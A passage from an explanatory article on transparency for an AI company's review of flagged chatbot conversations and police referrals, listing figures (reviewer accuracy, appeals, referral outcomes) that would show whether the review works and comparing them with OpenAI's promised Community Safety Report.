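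A company can also choose how strong a referral to make, even though nobody can undo a police visit. Where a crisis team exists, the company can send the case there instead of to armed officers. It can include the whole conversation, the evidence against its conclusion, and an estimate of how sure it is. If it later learns that a threatening passage came from a screenplay, it can tell the police at once.

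### Figures that would show whether review works

An outsider needs to know who reads the flags, how often reviewers disagree with the system, how accurate they are, and what happens to the people affected. The table lists a minimum set of figures for each reporting period and the closest equivalents that, according to Rijo and Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has promised for its first Community Safety Report.

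| Figure | What it would reveal | Nearest promise from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised, and the share that a person read | Whether software closes most cases alone | A description of how its systems detect, investigate and respond |
| Share of reviewed flags upheld | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the system | None |
| Misses and false alarms on planted cases, with the number of cases | How accurate reviewers are | An account of "the effectiveness of our safeguards", with no method named |
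| Typical reading time, and time from flag to referral | Whether reviewers have time to think, and whether urgent cases wait | None |
| Bans, appeals and reversals | How many mistakes users manage to correct | None |
| What the police found after each referral | How many referrals were justified | Anonymised examples |
| Known attackers who had used the service, and what reviewers did with their flags | Some of the misses | Possibly some of the examples |

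OpenAI has promised "relevant data" to support its findings, a phrase broad enough to cover every figure in the table but that doesn't require the company to publish any of them. It has also promised to share "meaningful findings", but Rijo observes that the company will decide which findings are meaningful. Hand-picked examples are the weakest substitute for the figures, because the company can choose a disrupted plot and leave out a family that woke up to armed police for no reason.

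The totals should be broken down by language and type of harm, since a stable average can hide a failure. In tests of four chatbots in May and June 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found that after one update to Google's Gemini, its failure rate stayed about the same overall but fell for some kinds of harm and rose for others. The same could happen to a classifier that feeds a review queue.

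Publishing the wording that triggers a flag would help attackers, but they would learn nothing useful from the fact that reviewers uphold 30 per cent of flags, so this is a weak reason for a company to withhold its figures. Privacy is a more serious concern. If a small country had one referral in six months, a report on its outcome could identify the person, so the company would have to combine small counts before publishing them.

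This would not be entirely new to OpenAI, because the Digital Services Act already requires the companies it covers to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and how many complaints led to a reversal. The Act does not require an equivalent error rate for human reviewers, but planted cases could provide one. An outside auditor should choose those cases and count the results, because a company that writes its own test can make it easier.
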